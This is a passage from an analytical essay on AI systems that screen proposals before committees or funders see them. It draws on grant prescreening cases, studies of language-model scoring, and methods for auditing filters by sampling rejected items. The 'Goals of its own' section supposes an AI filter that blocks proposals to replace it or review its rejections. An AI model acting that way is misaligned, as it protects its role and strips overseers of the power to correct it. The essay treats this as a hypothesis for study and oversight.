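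The table compares several standards. The last column covers a filter whose preferences are the opposite of the body's, so it passes on the worst option the body will accept.

| Minimum standard | Chance that nothing qualifies | Average value if tastes are unrelated | Average value if tastes are opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
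| 0.9 | 59% | 0.39 | 0.39 |

When the filter's tastes are unrelated to the body's, a standard of 0.6 is close to the best the body can do, but a standard of 0.9 is worse than having no standard because the body usually ends up with nothing. The 0.6 standard helps even more against a filter with opposite tastes, raising the average from 0.17 to 0.68.

### Why the body can secure half

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, proved that with a suitable minimum standard, the body always gets at least half the value it would get by searching the same options itself. The body doesn't need to know anything about the filter's preferences to set this standard. It can choose one that the best option has an even chance of meeting, with a small adjustment if many options have exactly the same value.

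To see why this works, call the standard t. Half the time, at least one option meets it and the body gets at least t, which contributes t/2 to its average. An option's bonus is any value it has above t. If only one option qualifies, the filter has to let that one through, so the body gets its full bonus. For each option, the chance that no other qualifies is at least one half, so the body collects, on average, at least half of that option's expected bonus.

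Together, these give the body at least half the sum of t and all the expected bonuses. The best option is worth no more than that sum on average, so the body gets at least half of the best option's average value.

In the example with five options, this method gives a standard of about 0.87 and an average value of 0.47. That average is more than half of 0.83, but much less than the 0.74 that a standard of 0.6 gives. The higher standard guards against the worst possible case, but a body that knows its own case can often do better.

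No standard can guarantee the body more than half of what it would average if it saw every proposal. Suppose one plan is certain to be worth 1, while another has a 1% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worthless. The filter prefers the safe plan. If the body could see both, it would average 1.99. If its standard admits the safe plan, the filter always passes that plan on and the body gets 1. If its standard excludes the safe plan, the body gets 100 one time in a hundred, which also averages 1.

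Kleinberg and Kleinberg found a better guarantee, about 63%, for cases where the filter's preferences are unrelated to the body's. If the body can also see how much the filter gains from each option, the guarantee rises towards 75% as the number of options grows. The body achieves this by setting a higher standard for the options that the filter gains most from.

Many bodies choose several proposals at once. Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* that the one-half guarantee extends to many such decisions, including choosing up to a fixed number of proposals. To get this guarantee, the body may have to reserve places on the list as well as set a minimum standard for each proposal.

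In one of their examples, the body can choose two of three projects. Two are safe and worth 1 each. The third is risky, with a 25% chance of being worth 12 and otherwise worth nothing. The filter prefers the safe projects, so it always forwards both, and the body gets 2. If the body announces that it will accept at most one safe project, the filter forwards one of them and adds the risky project whenever it is worth 12. The body's average rises to 4, compared with 4.75 if it could see everything.

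The guarantee is weaker when projects with different costs compete for one budget. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) proves that the body can still secure more than 41% of the value of full search, and that no acceptance rule can guarantee more than about 48%. If the body simply sets a standard for the package's total value, it secures at least 30%.

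### What the guarantee requires

All these results assume that the body can judge what it is shown. In the five-option example, suppose the members wrongly think that one in five of the substandard options meets the standard of 0.6. With a filter whose tastes are unrelated to theirs, their average falls from 0.74 to 0.67. If they can't judge the options at all, the standard has no effect and their average returns to 0.50.

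The outcome can be much worse than that. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) studies a principal who can rule options out in advance but can't check the value of the one the agent chooses. In a version of the paper's example, the agent chooses one of ten suppliers, each with a 10% chance of being good. The agent ranks the suppliers in a fixed order, whatever their quality. Whichever suppliers the principal allows, it gets a good one only 10% of the time. If the principal could check quality and require a good supplier, it would get one about 65% of the time, which is how often at least one of the ten is good. With 100 suppliers, each with a 1% chance of being good, the figures are 1% and 63%.

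This matters because the AI that screens proposals may also write the summaries that members read. If members use those summaries to check a proposal against their standard, they are relying on the AI's judgement again.

The body also has to know roughly how many options the filter screened. Kleinberg and Kleinberg's results suggest that this may matter more than knowing the filter's preferences. A standard of 0.91 gives the body about 0.95 on average if there were 50 options, but only 0.36 if there were five. A body that sees only the shortlist may be unable to tell which number is closer to the truth.

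Members must also keep to their standard even when rejecting an option leaves them worse off. If the filter forwards an option worth 0.5, accepting it is better than getting nothing. But if the filter's operator expects members to give in, it can keep forwarding its favourite, and the average falls back to 0.50.

The standard helps members only if the filter takes it into account. If an AI filter ignores the standard and passes on its favourite anyway, that option is worth more than 0.6 only 40% of the time. Members who keep to their standard then get 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32, on average, which is less than they would get with no standard. A city could prevent this by, for example, writing the standard into the filter's instructions.

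The most important assumption for negative agenda control is that the filter would rather forward an acceptable option than forward nothing. Abdi and colleagues show how the guarantee fails without it. If the only option is worth 1 to the body and 0 to the filter, the filter loses nothing by withholding it, and the body may get 0. A gatekeeper that prefers the status quo has an even stronger reason to withhold. The chair who wanted to keep the 30-metre height limit would still withhold proposals for a limit of 60, even if the body promised to accept only excellent ones.

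A minimum standard can protect a body from a filter that favours some new proposals over others, but not from one that favours the status quo. Requiring the filter to always send something wouldn't solve the problem, because the filter could send a proposal that members are sure to reject.

The one-half guarantee also depends on the options' values being independent of one another. The argument for it relies on a good chance that an excellent option will be the only one to qualify. If the best proposals tend to arrive together, that chance could be much smaller, and a filter that dislikes the very best one will often have another acceptable proposal to send instead.

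### Proposals that nobody writes

Gatekeeping also affects which proposals people write. Kleinberg and Kleinberg note that once a principal says what it will accept, the agent has a reason to look for solutions within those limits. This can be useful, since residents who know that the assembly rejects proposals without a budget will include one. But if the criteria are secret, residents have to guess them from what happened to earlier proposals. Someone whose proposal on rents disappeared because it had no budget may conclude that the filter blocks anything about rents.

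People may then stop submitting proposals they expect the filter to drop. Suppose residents submit 100 proposals to tighten the rules on landlords and 100 to loosen them. The filter passes 60 of the first group and 10 of the second. Many who wanted looser rules decide a one-in-ten chance isn't worth a weekend's work, so the next year residents submit only 20 proposals to loosen them. The filter hasn't changed, so it passes two and drops 18.

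The filter's records now look much better because the number of withheld proposals to loosen the rules has fallen from 90 to 18, but the assembly sees only two such proposals instead of ten. Even the share of proposals that got through could be misleading. If the 20 who persisted had learned to write in a style that the filter favours, it might have passed ten of their proposals. Their success rate of 50% would be close to the other side's 60%, and the records would not show the 80 proposals that nobody submitted.

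These 80 proposals don't appear in any count of missed approvals, although some would probably have won a majority. They resemble the grievances that Bachrach and Baratz thought people might never raise.

A gatekeeper can also discourage proposals without rejecting any. Kleinberg and Kleinberg describe research on organisations in which managers use paperwork to make some kinds of proposals harder to submit than others. If an AI system requires a detailed impact assessment for any proposal that mentions rents, but accepts one page on parking, it may receive few proposals on rents and pass all of them.

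Secrecy probably makes this self-censorship worse. A member of Congress may introduce a hopeless bill because it gets her publicity or shows her constituents where she stands. A resident gets neither benefit when a filter rejects her proposal in secret. This is a prediction from people's incentives, and no field study appears to have measured how many proposals an AI filter discourages.

If the effect is large, a body may need to accept some proposals it would otherwise turn down. Armstrong and Vickers reach a similar conclusion in a second model, where the agent has to work to find projects. The principal may do best to allow some projects that are slightly bad for it, because an agent who expects too many refusals will stop looking.

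## AI systems that screen proposals, and which way they lean

The city with the AI filter is imaginary, but some research funders already use AI to remove proposals before experts review them, mainly because there is so much to read. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that 12 funders received 57% more applications on average in 2025 than in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Such tools make applications quicker to write, but Salmon's *the challenges of grant assessment reform* (2026) notes that tighter finances have also increased the pressure on researchers to win grants.

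### A filter with two human checkers

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, runs a yearly competition that awards biomedical research projects in Spain and Portugal up to €1 million each. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the filter that the foundation applies to researchers' proposals before peer review.

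The filter consists of three language models that classify text but don't generate it. Their developers trained them on earlier proposals and reviewers' scores, from 1 to 8. Each model puts a new proposal in a bottom, middle or top class. In the 2023 round, the bottom class meant a score below 5.54. The filter flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two experts who have served on earlier selection committees then look at it, and if either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes on to full review.

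In 2022 the foundation tested the filter without letting it affect the results. All 546 eligible proposals went through normal review, so the foundation could see what happened to the ones it would have removed. The filter flagged 116 and the experts restored 30 of them, which left 86 to remove. One of the 86 won a grant. About 5% of proposals in this competition win, so removing 86 at random would have eliminated about four winners.

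The foundation has used the filter in actual funding calls since 2023. "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2025) reports that the filter and the experts removed 76 of 714 proposals, reviewers assessed the other 638, and 34 won funding. Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* (2025) adds that the models had flagged 122 proposals and the experts had reinstated 46 of them.

| Round | Proposals | AI flagged | Experts rescued | Removed |
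|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

The "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2026) reports that the filter and the experts removed 78 of 800 proposals that year, and one applicant withdrew after a flag. Of the 721 that went to review, 32 won.

These results are weaker evidence for the importance of the human checkers than Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest. None of the 30 proposals that the experts rescued in the trial reached the interview stage. Only one of the 35 rescued in 2023 did, and it didn't win. Both experts approved the removal of the flagged proposal that went on to win. They also voted to discard a later winner among the 13 unflagged proposals that the foundation had slipped into their pile. The pile held only these two winners, which is too few to estimate an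 error rate.

At a workshop after the trial, the experts worried that knowing an algorithm had already rejected a proposal would make them less neutral. The foundation replied that they should rescue anything doubtful, because an unnecessary rescue only adds a few reviews, while a mistaken removal loses a good project. The experts may have followed this advice, since they agreed with 74% of the flags in 2022, 64% in 2023 and 62% in 2025, although the proposals and the models also changed.

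The foundation e-mails applicants whose proposals it dismisses. Applicants could not appeal when Carbonell Cortés and colleagues wrote about the process, and the researchers called this a major concern because the experts make only a superficial check. The rules in "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) also bar anyone who led a proposal that failed the 2026 content check from leading one in 2027. The same ban applies to people whose proposals scored below 5.50 in full peer review.

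The 18 highest-scoring proposals in each of five fields normally go to interview. If the filter removes one that would have been among the 18, the proposal in nineteenth place gets the interview instead, so the foundation still gives out the money.

### Half the applications rejected unread

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, funds CRANE, a British network for cybersecurity research. In June 2026 CRANE invited researchers to apply for up to £50,000 per project from a total of about £580,000. In the call document, CRANE (2026) warned applicants that "we may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". It added that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that an award panel would make the final ranking decisions. The summary on its website, *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, left out the warning, so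 applicants had to open the full document to find it.

Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported on 25 September that AI had rejected half the applications before any human read them. Academics objected, and ten days later the magazine's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE had committed to reviewing all the applications again.

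CRANE could have kept every promise in its call document and still rejected half the applications this way. The panel would still make the final ranking, but only of the applications that reached it. Reviewers would still be accountable for their reviews, but the applications that the AI rejected would have no reviews. The panel also had to consider the balance of topics and could settle ties in favour of early-career researchers, but it couldn't do either for applications it never received.

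Under CRANE's rules, the panel may recommend spending less than the full amount if too few applications are good enough. If the AI removes good applications, weaker projects may win in their place, or CRANE may hold the money back. Holding the money back is closer to what happens in a legislature, where blocking a bill leaves things as they are.

### How well language models score proposals

Whether a filter like CRANE's loses many good applications depends on how closely its scores match the judgement of the people it replaces. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), the largest available test, compared the scores of six language models with those of human reviewers and panel members on 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils. It measured the match with rank correlations, which are 1 if two sets of scores put the applications in the same order and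 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Individual scores from the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, were unreliable. The researchers averaged ten scores for each application, produced with varied instructions, and these averages had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores and 0.17 with the panel members'.

These numbers look low partly because people also disagree with one another. Two reviewers' scores correlated at 0.24 on average, and the model's correlation with a single reviewer was close to that, at 0.19. The gap was much larger at the panel stage, where two panel members' scores correlated at 0.38 and the model's correlation with one member was 0.14. Panel members may agree more because they have usually read the same reviews before scoring.

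The table shows roughly how much of the top tenth, by the human scores, a filter would lose with such correlations. We assume that both sets of scores follow bell curves.

| Rank correlation | Lost if the filter cuts the lowest 10% | Lost if it cuts the lowest 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 10% | 50% |
| 0.17 (AI and panel averages) | 5% | 38% |
| 0.26 (AI and reviewer averages) | 3% | 31% |
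| 0.38 (two panel members) | 2% | 23% |

A filter that used the model's scores to remove half the applications would lose 38% of the panel's favourites, which is not much better than a lottery. If it removed only the lowest tenth, roughly the share that "la Caixa" removes, it would lose 5%. This fits the study's suggestion that such scores might help identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection but seem too weak to replace experts at the final stage.

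The results may understate what current systems can do, because all six models had openly available weights and were small by the standards of late 2026. We also can't tell from the figures how accurate CRANE's tool was.

An earlier test on an old and much smaller set of proposals gave similar results. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.22 between models and experts. The highest, 0.33, came from a model that was given only the titles and summaries, and was a little over half the correlation between the human reviewers. A model that does best without the main text is probably responding more to the topic or the presentation than to the details of the method.

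The proposals in that test, which come from a Swedish medical funder, are well known because Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold showed in 1997 that the funder's reviewers favoured men and people they had personal connections to. A model that agreed more closely with those reviewers would therefore not necessarily have been a better judge.

People who run a filter face a similar problem when they test it against their own past decisions. Stanford University's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test on more than 200 past applications in which AI was as good as generalist reviewers at spotting the ones that the university's programme had eventually funded. It cost about $200, compared with $3,000 for the usual process. But if applications had to make the human shortlist to win, the list of winners can't include any good application that the human reviewers dropped, and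 the AI would get no credit for finding one. Clinton had the same difficulty with congressional votes, which include only bills that had already got past the gatekeeper.

Other funders have instead restricted reviewers' use of AI. The European Research Council, which funds basic research across the EU, forbids its reviewers to delegate the evaluation of proposals to AI. According to Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, the US National Institutes of Health and the Australian Research Council have banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write reviews because of concerns about accuracy, confidentiality and bias. These bans don't necessarily cover a filter that the funder itself runs before sending proposals to reviewers.

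### A system that both writes and filters

AI filters also appear in systems that help people deliberate. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, helps a small group find a statement its members can agree on about a political question. Each member writes an opinion, and then one language model drafts many group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings under the Schulze rule, a voting rule based on chains of one-to-one wins. The members see only the top-ranked drafts. They criticise the winning statement, and the system writes new versions and repeats the process.

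The ranking step is an unusual filter because it is meant to predict what the members themselves would choose. If the predictions are right and one draft would beat every other draft head to head, the Schulze rule ranks it first and the members see it. The AI at "la Caixa" instead predicts which class of score a proposal belongs to, and the funder decides how to use the prediction.

Small errors can still matter because the groups are small. Suppose three of five members prefer draft X to draft Y. If the model gets one of those three wrong, it will predict that Y wins by three to two. A system that shows only one draft will then leave out X, but if it shows four, X will probably be among them and the members can correct the mistake. The errors may also fall more often on members with unusual opinions, since the model will have had fewer similar people to learn from.

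The system has a different kind of power when it writes the drafts. If no draft proposes a compromise that four of the five members would have liked, even a perfect ranking can't select it. The members' criticisms offer some protection, because a member can complain that the statement leaves something out, but nobody can complain in the same way about a draft that the ranking step discarded. To find out which step was responsible for a result, researchers could have people write the drafts and have the AI only rank them.

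Tessler and colleagues tested the system with more than 5,000 people, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators. They also found that successful statements included dissenting opinions while respecting the majority. This suggests that an AI that looks for agreement need not leave minorities out. But the finding covers the whole process, including the members' criticisms and the rewriting, so we can't tell from it whether the ranking step alone leans against minorities.

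### Learning from past decisions

A filter can be inaccurate without leaning in any direction. If its mistakes fall evenly on every kind of proposal, they work like a lottery. Some of the experts at "la Caixa" suggested a lottery as a fairer and cheaper alternative, but the foundation decided against it because about 30% of the proposals that reached peer review were still immature. A majority party blocks bills in one direction because its members want different policies from the rest of the chamber. If an AI filter blocks one kind of proposal more than another, there must be some other cause.

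One possible reason is that the filter learned from past decisions that leaned the same way. The experts at "la Caixa" asked which criteria the models used and were told there were none. The models use only statistical similarities between a new proposal and earlier ones. If past reviewers undervalued some kind of research, a model that predicts their scores well will also score it too low.

Before the trial, the foundation checked its earlier reviews and found no evidence of systematic bias by gender or geography. It also gave the models no personal information about applicants. Over the 2025 and 2026 rounds together, however, 11.5% of proposals led by women failed to get past the filter and its checkers, compared with 9.0% of those led by men. A gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in ten if the underlying rates were equal, so it is weak evidence of a real difference.

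The gap was larger at the next stage, where human reviewers scored the remaining proposals and sent 10.8% of the women's and 15.2% of the men's to interview. We would expect this pattern if the filter had learned a preference from the reviewers, but also if the proposals differed in ways that should affect both the filtering and the scoring. The results by field show no stable lean. Cardiovascular and metabolic research lost the largest share of its proposals in 2025, at 14%, and the smallest in 2026, at 7%.

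Annual retraining could strengthen a lean. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues plan to treat removed proposals as examples of weak ones in the training data, although no reviewer has scored them. Suppose reviewers would fund ten of 100 proposals on new topics and ten of 100 on established topics. The filter mistakenly removes 30 of the proposals on new topics at random, and reviewers fund seven of the remaining 70. If the next year's training data count all 30 as failures, the success rate on new topics will look like 7% instead of 10%. That would push the models toward flagging such proposals, even though the reviewers' opinions haven't changed. The foundation relies on its human experts to catch such errors when they prepare the data.

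Past winners also differ from rejected proposals in style. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) reports that proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing were four percentage points more likely to win money from the National Institutes of Health, and tended to resemble projects that had won before. The agency bans generative AI from peer review, so these awards don't show that an AI filter prefers such writing. But a filter trained on them could learn to prefer it.

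Language models may have this preference without any such training. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues gave several models pairs of descriptions, one written by a person and the other by a language model. Both described the same kind of item, such as a product or a scientific paper. The models chose the machine-written description more often than human judges did. If a grant filter has the same tendency, it will favour applicants who use AI to write, whatever they propose. That would change policy only if those applicants want different things from everyone else. In the city, for example, landlords' associations might use AI to write their proposals more often than tenants do.

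### Rules that look neutral

The rules that people choose for a filter also make it lean one way, sometimes without their meaning it to. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two imaginary researchers. One wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers, which has no established dataset, no agreed measure of success and no news-industry partner. The other wants to study a popular English-language system and already has data and early results. A panel can reasonably call the second project more feasible. If panels always do so, the first language "stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before".

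This is an argument about human panels, not a measurement of any filter. But it applies more strongly to a filter, because a human panel can make an exception. If an operator tells an AI to reject every proposal that lacks preliminary data, the first researcher's proposal never reaches anyone who could decide the question is worth the extra year.

Some of the operator's choices affect how much a filter removes, and can also increase or reduce its lean. In the trial at "la Caixa", all three models put 116 proposals in the bottom class, at least two put 160 there, and at least one put 216 there. The foundation required all three to agree, which almost halved the number of flags compared with counting any single model's. But if the models share a bias against some subject, requiring agreement will do little to protect proposals on it, because they will all make the same mistake.

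People can read written rules and object to them, but it is harder to challenge standards that a model has learned from examples. The foundation tries to explain its models' results by deleting one section of a proposal at a time and checking how the result changes. In one case, removing the section on ethical and social questions raised a proposal's score. An applicant who learned this might reasonably decide to write less about ethics, which the foundation presumably does not want.

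### Unusual proposals

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues warned the experts that the models might flag a proposal for being too innovative or too different from earlier ones. Both winners the experts missed in the trial were very unlike the projects that normally succeed. Reviewers had also disagreed about the flagged one, and some thought its impact would be too local.

Disagreement of this kind is a particular problem for a filter that predicts typical scores. Suppose a funder pays only for proposals that score above 7. Conventional proposals all score 5.8. Among unusual proposals, nine in ten score 5 and one in ten scores 8. A filter that removes everything likely to score below 5.54 will pass all the conventional proposals and remove all the unusual ones. Nine in ten of the proposals it removes would have scored below 5.54, but the rest were the only ones the funder would have paid for.

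So a filter can be accurate on average and still remove the proposals that matter most. CRANE wrote in its call document that "speculative and adventurous proposals are welcome". Whether its AI passed or rejected such proposals isn't public, and the tool may work quite differently from the one at "la Caixa". But this kind of mistake would harm a network that wants adventurous research more than it would harm most others.

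Filters that summarise public comments can lean against minorities for a simpler reason. They may select ideas by how many people suggest them rather than how many would support them. Suppose 1,000 residents write to the city about a new square, and an AI passes the ten most common suggestions to the assembly. Only 15 people ask for step-free access, so it doesn't make the list. Perhaps 90% of the assembly would have voted for it, which makes leaving it out a missed approval.

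There is little evidence on how often filters wrongly screen out unusual proposals. The trial at "la Caixa" provides a single case, a winning proposal that the filter had flagged. The scoring studies report how well models match experts across all applications, and a model could do fairly well on that measure while judging the few unusual applications badly.

### Goals of its own

A model could also lean because it has a goal that nobody gave it. If someone proposed that the city's assembly replace its AI filter, or have a person read everything the filter rejects, a filter that tended to preserve its own role would hold the proposal back. This lean would be more like a party's than leans from other sources, because the filter would be blocking proposals that led to outcomes that conflicted with its goal.

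A filter with a goal would also behave differently from one with an accidental bias. If the bias is against a certain style, an applicant can get a proposal through by rewriting it, but rewriting won't help if the filter has a goal and can still predict what the proposal would do.

The grant cases contain no evidence that a model used its screening choices to pursue a goal. The models at "la Caixa" only sort texts into three classes, and their design gives them no information about what happens afterwards, so it's hard to see how they could. It's easier to see how a general-purpose model could, if it knows about the institution it serves and can reason about the effects of its decisions. Studies that compare a model's scores with experts' scores can't settle whether a model does this, because they don't test whether it treats proposals differently when it has something at stake.

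### How a filter differs from a party

A majority party controls the agenda of one chamber, but one AI model can screen proposals for many institutions, so the same mistake can block a proposal at all of them. Suppose a researcher sends an unusual proposal to three funders, each of which has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If the funders decide independently, all three will reject it about 3% of the time. If they all use the same model with the same instructions, a proposal that one rejects will be rejected by all three, so the chance is 30%. Computer scientists call this problem algorithmic monoculture.

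Using different models would help, but perhaps less than one might hope. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, the models' scores correlated at 0.34 with one another but only 0.22 with the experts' scores. Some of the agreement between models may reflect real qualities that the experts overlooked. But if some of it reflects shared mistakes, a second model is more likely than average to reject a researcher whom the first rejected.

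An AI filter also doesn't need anyone's vote to keep its position, so it can lean in a direction that no member of the voting body supports. A party that blocks too much, by contrast, has to compensate the centrists it hurts, or they may join the other side and force a vote on the blocked proposals. The only people close enough to restrain the filter are human checkers, such as the experts at "la Caixa", and they see only the proposals it flags.

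On the other hand, a filter is much easier to remove than a majority party. House Republicans spent forty years in the minority before 1994, while CRANE gave in ten days after the first news report. A filter's owner can also correct it by retraining the model or rewriting its instructions, but a party leader can't change her members' opinions that way.

That makes the owner more important than a party leader, who depends on her members. If the owner likes the way the filter leans, the lean will stay. The owner can also change it by accident. "la Caixa" retrains its models every year and may adjust the score that defines the bottom class, so a proposal that passes one year might fail the next, even if the foundation's priorities haven't changed. An institution can switch to a new version of a model without its voting body noticing, whereas a change in control of the House is public.

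## Testing whether a filter is steering decisions

A city can't tell whether its AI filter is steering the assembly just by looking at the assembly's votes on the proposals that get through. Suppose the filter passed 500 of 1,000 proposals, the assembly adopted 140 of those 500, and a year later its members regretted adopting only three. These results would be the same whether the members would have adopted none of the other 500 proposals or 300 of them.

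Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use the example of bail. We find out whether a defendant fails to return to court only if the judge releases him, so the cases with known outcomes aren't a random sample of all cases. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem at a company that made small loans. When an AI system would have refused a loan that a human officer granted, the repayment records showed which of them was right, but no such records existed for loans that the AI would have granted and the officer refused.

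A city's records are one-sided in the same way. The city can run last year's shortlist through a stricter filter and count how many of the 140 adopted proposals it would drop. But the records don't show how many of the proposals rejected by the current filter would have been adopted. Testing only on the cases that got through can also give misleading results about the rest. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on lending algorithms in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented how accurate and fair the algorithms were for all applicants.

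Missing evidence about rejected proposals is easily mistaken for good news. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook for research funders, says that the filter at "la Caixa" evaluates itself in the sense that each rejected proposal is a "win", since it needs no more human work. That measure also counts it as a success when the filter rejects a proposal that would have won funding.

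The foundation's 2022 trial, described by Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, was a much better test because every proposal still went through normal review. One of the 86 proposals marked for removal won funding, a result Newman-Griffis and colleagues call a high level of accuracy. Removing 86 proposals at random would have done at least as well about one time in 20, so the trial is fairly good evidence that the process is better than random removal, though it can't show how much better.

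### Sending a sample of rejected proposals to the members

A body that can't review every proposal can review a random sample of those the filter rejected. The city would mix these into the shortlist unmarked, so that members judge them like any others, and then count how many the assembly adopts.

Suppose the assembly votes on a sample of 50 of the 500 rejected proposals and adopts six. The estimated missed-approval rate is then 12%, or 60 of the 500. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 6% to 24%, or about 28 to 119 proposals.

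Whether 60 missed approvals is a lot depends on how many popular proposals the filter let through. The assembly adopted 140 from the original shortlist, so it would have adopted about 200 in all. The filter let through about 70% of these, a percentage called its recall. If the number of missed approvals is between 28 and 119, recall ranges from 83% down to 54%.

Lawyers already run tests like this. In large lawsuits, each side must hand over its relevant documents, and software often sets most of the files aside before anyone reads them. A 2018 order from the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig.*, required a sample of 3,000 documents when a party used such software. Of these, 2,000 came from the files the software had excluded, 500 from those reviewers had judged irrelevant and 500 from those they had judged relevant. A lawyer who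 knew the subject then assessed all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. The other side received the results and a copy of every relevant document the search had missed, except those that were legally privileged.

The order describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate search, but it also requires the parties to consider whether the missed documents were new and important or repeated what they already had. A city should do the same, since missing 60 proposals about park benches may matter less than missing one about rents.

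Members should also see the original text of the sampled proposals. If they relied on summaries by the same AI, an unfair summary could lead them to reject a proposal too, and the test would seem to confirm the filter's decision.

A city also shouldn't keep testing until it gets a result it likes. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns that lawyers who repeatedly adjust a search and sample again tend to stop when chance has given them an over-optimistic result. Suppose the city will approve its filter if the assembly adopts no more than three of the 50 sampled proposals. A filter with a true missed-approval rate of 12% has about a 13% chance of passing. If the city tests the same filter five times with fresh samples, it has about a 50% chance of passing at least once.

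Even a large sample can be less precise than it sounds. Lawyers call the share of unread documents that are relevant "elusion", and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes their odd fixation on samples of 2,399, which are large enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that the margin of error is several times larger for recall, the share of all relevant documents that were found. For example, suppose software sets aside 100,000 documents as irrelevant, but 48 of a sample of 2,400 (2%) turn out to be relevant. The software probably missed between 1,500 and 2,600 relevant documents. If the lawyers had found 2,000, recall could be between 43% and 57%. A sample like this can expose a major failure, but it can't guarantee that the software missed little.

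The test must change when members choose one winner from a list, because removing a losing option can change the winner, as it did in the garden vote. For a random sample of these decisions, the city could ask members to rank the full list, then check whether the winner is the same with and without the options the filter removed.

### Telling error from steering

A missed-approval rate of 12% shows that the filter makes mistakes, but not that it is steering decisions. Honest mistakes should affect popular proposals on every side at about the same rate. If the filter is steering, missed approvals will be concentrated where it gains from keeping the status quo or from helping a rival proposal.

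To check this, someone who doesn't know which proposals the filter rejected can label each proposal by topic and by the direction it would move policy. Suppose half of the 500 rejected proposals would loosen the rules on landlords and half would tighten them. The city samples 25 from each half, and the assembly adopts five that loosen the rules and one that tightens them.

The difference may be due to chance, since a split at least this uneven would occur about 19% of the time even if the true rates were equal. If the true rates were 20% and 4%, the city would need about 65 proposals from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they were 15% and 9%, it would need about 460 from each side, which is far more than the filter rejected all year. The city would have to combine several years of results, which works only if nobody changed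 the filter during those years.

Even a real difference in missed-approval rates doesn't prove that the filter favors one side. The assembly may prefer proposals to loosen the rules, in which case it would adopt more of them from any set. So the city has to compare what the filter withheld with what it let through. The table shows two filters with the same missed approvals and the same total of 140 proposals adopted from the shortlist.

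| Filter | Direction of proposal | Adopted from shortlist | Missed approvals | Share of popular proposals withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loosen rules | 117 | 50 | 30% |
| A | Tighten rules | 23 | 10 | 30% |
| B | Loosen rules | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| B | Tighten rules | 90 | 10 | 10% |

Filter A withholds popular proposals to loosen the rules at the same rate as popular proposals to tighten them. Filter B withholds half of the popular proposals to loosen the rules and only a tenth of those to tighten them. An auditor who looked only at the withheld proposals couldn't tell the two filters apart.

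An overall average can also hide bias on particular subjects. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4 million job applications to 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and models built by one company, pymetrics, recommended some applicants based on the results. Under a US guideline, a group's selection rate deserves scrutiny if it is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, well within the guideline. But among individual positions with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact on Black applicants.

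That figure allows for the number of positions the researchers tested. Without the correction it would have been 17.6%. A city that tests many topics has the same problem. If it checks 20 topics at the 5% level and the filter isn't biased on any of them, it still has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It can avoid this by choosing a few topics before it sees the results, or by requiring stronger evidence for each.

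A more basic limitation is that the hiring data don't show which rejected applicants the employers would have hired. The audit found unequal rejection rates but couldn't count missed approvals. To count those, a body has to judge some of the cases its filter turned down.

### Changing one feature at a time

If a filter withholds too many popular proposals from one side, the city can use paired tests to look for the cause. In each test, it submits the same proposal twice with one feature changed, such as the resident's name or the writing style. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces this method to labour economists who sent employers matched, fictitious job applications with different names. Since everything else stays the same, the changed feature must explain any consistent difference in the decisions.

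Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used the method on 14 language models. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles for real US job advertisements and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone screening. The profiles in a pair differed only in the name, which was either distinctively Black or distinctively white.

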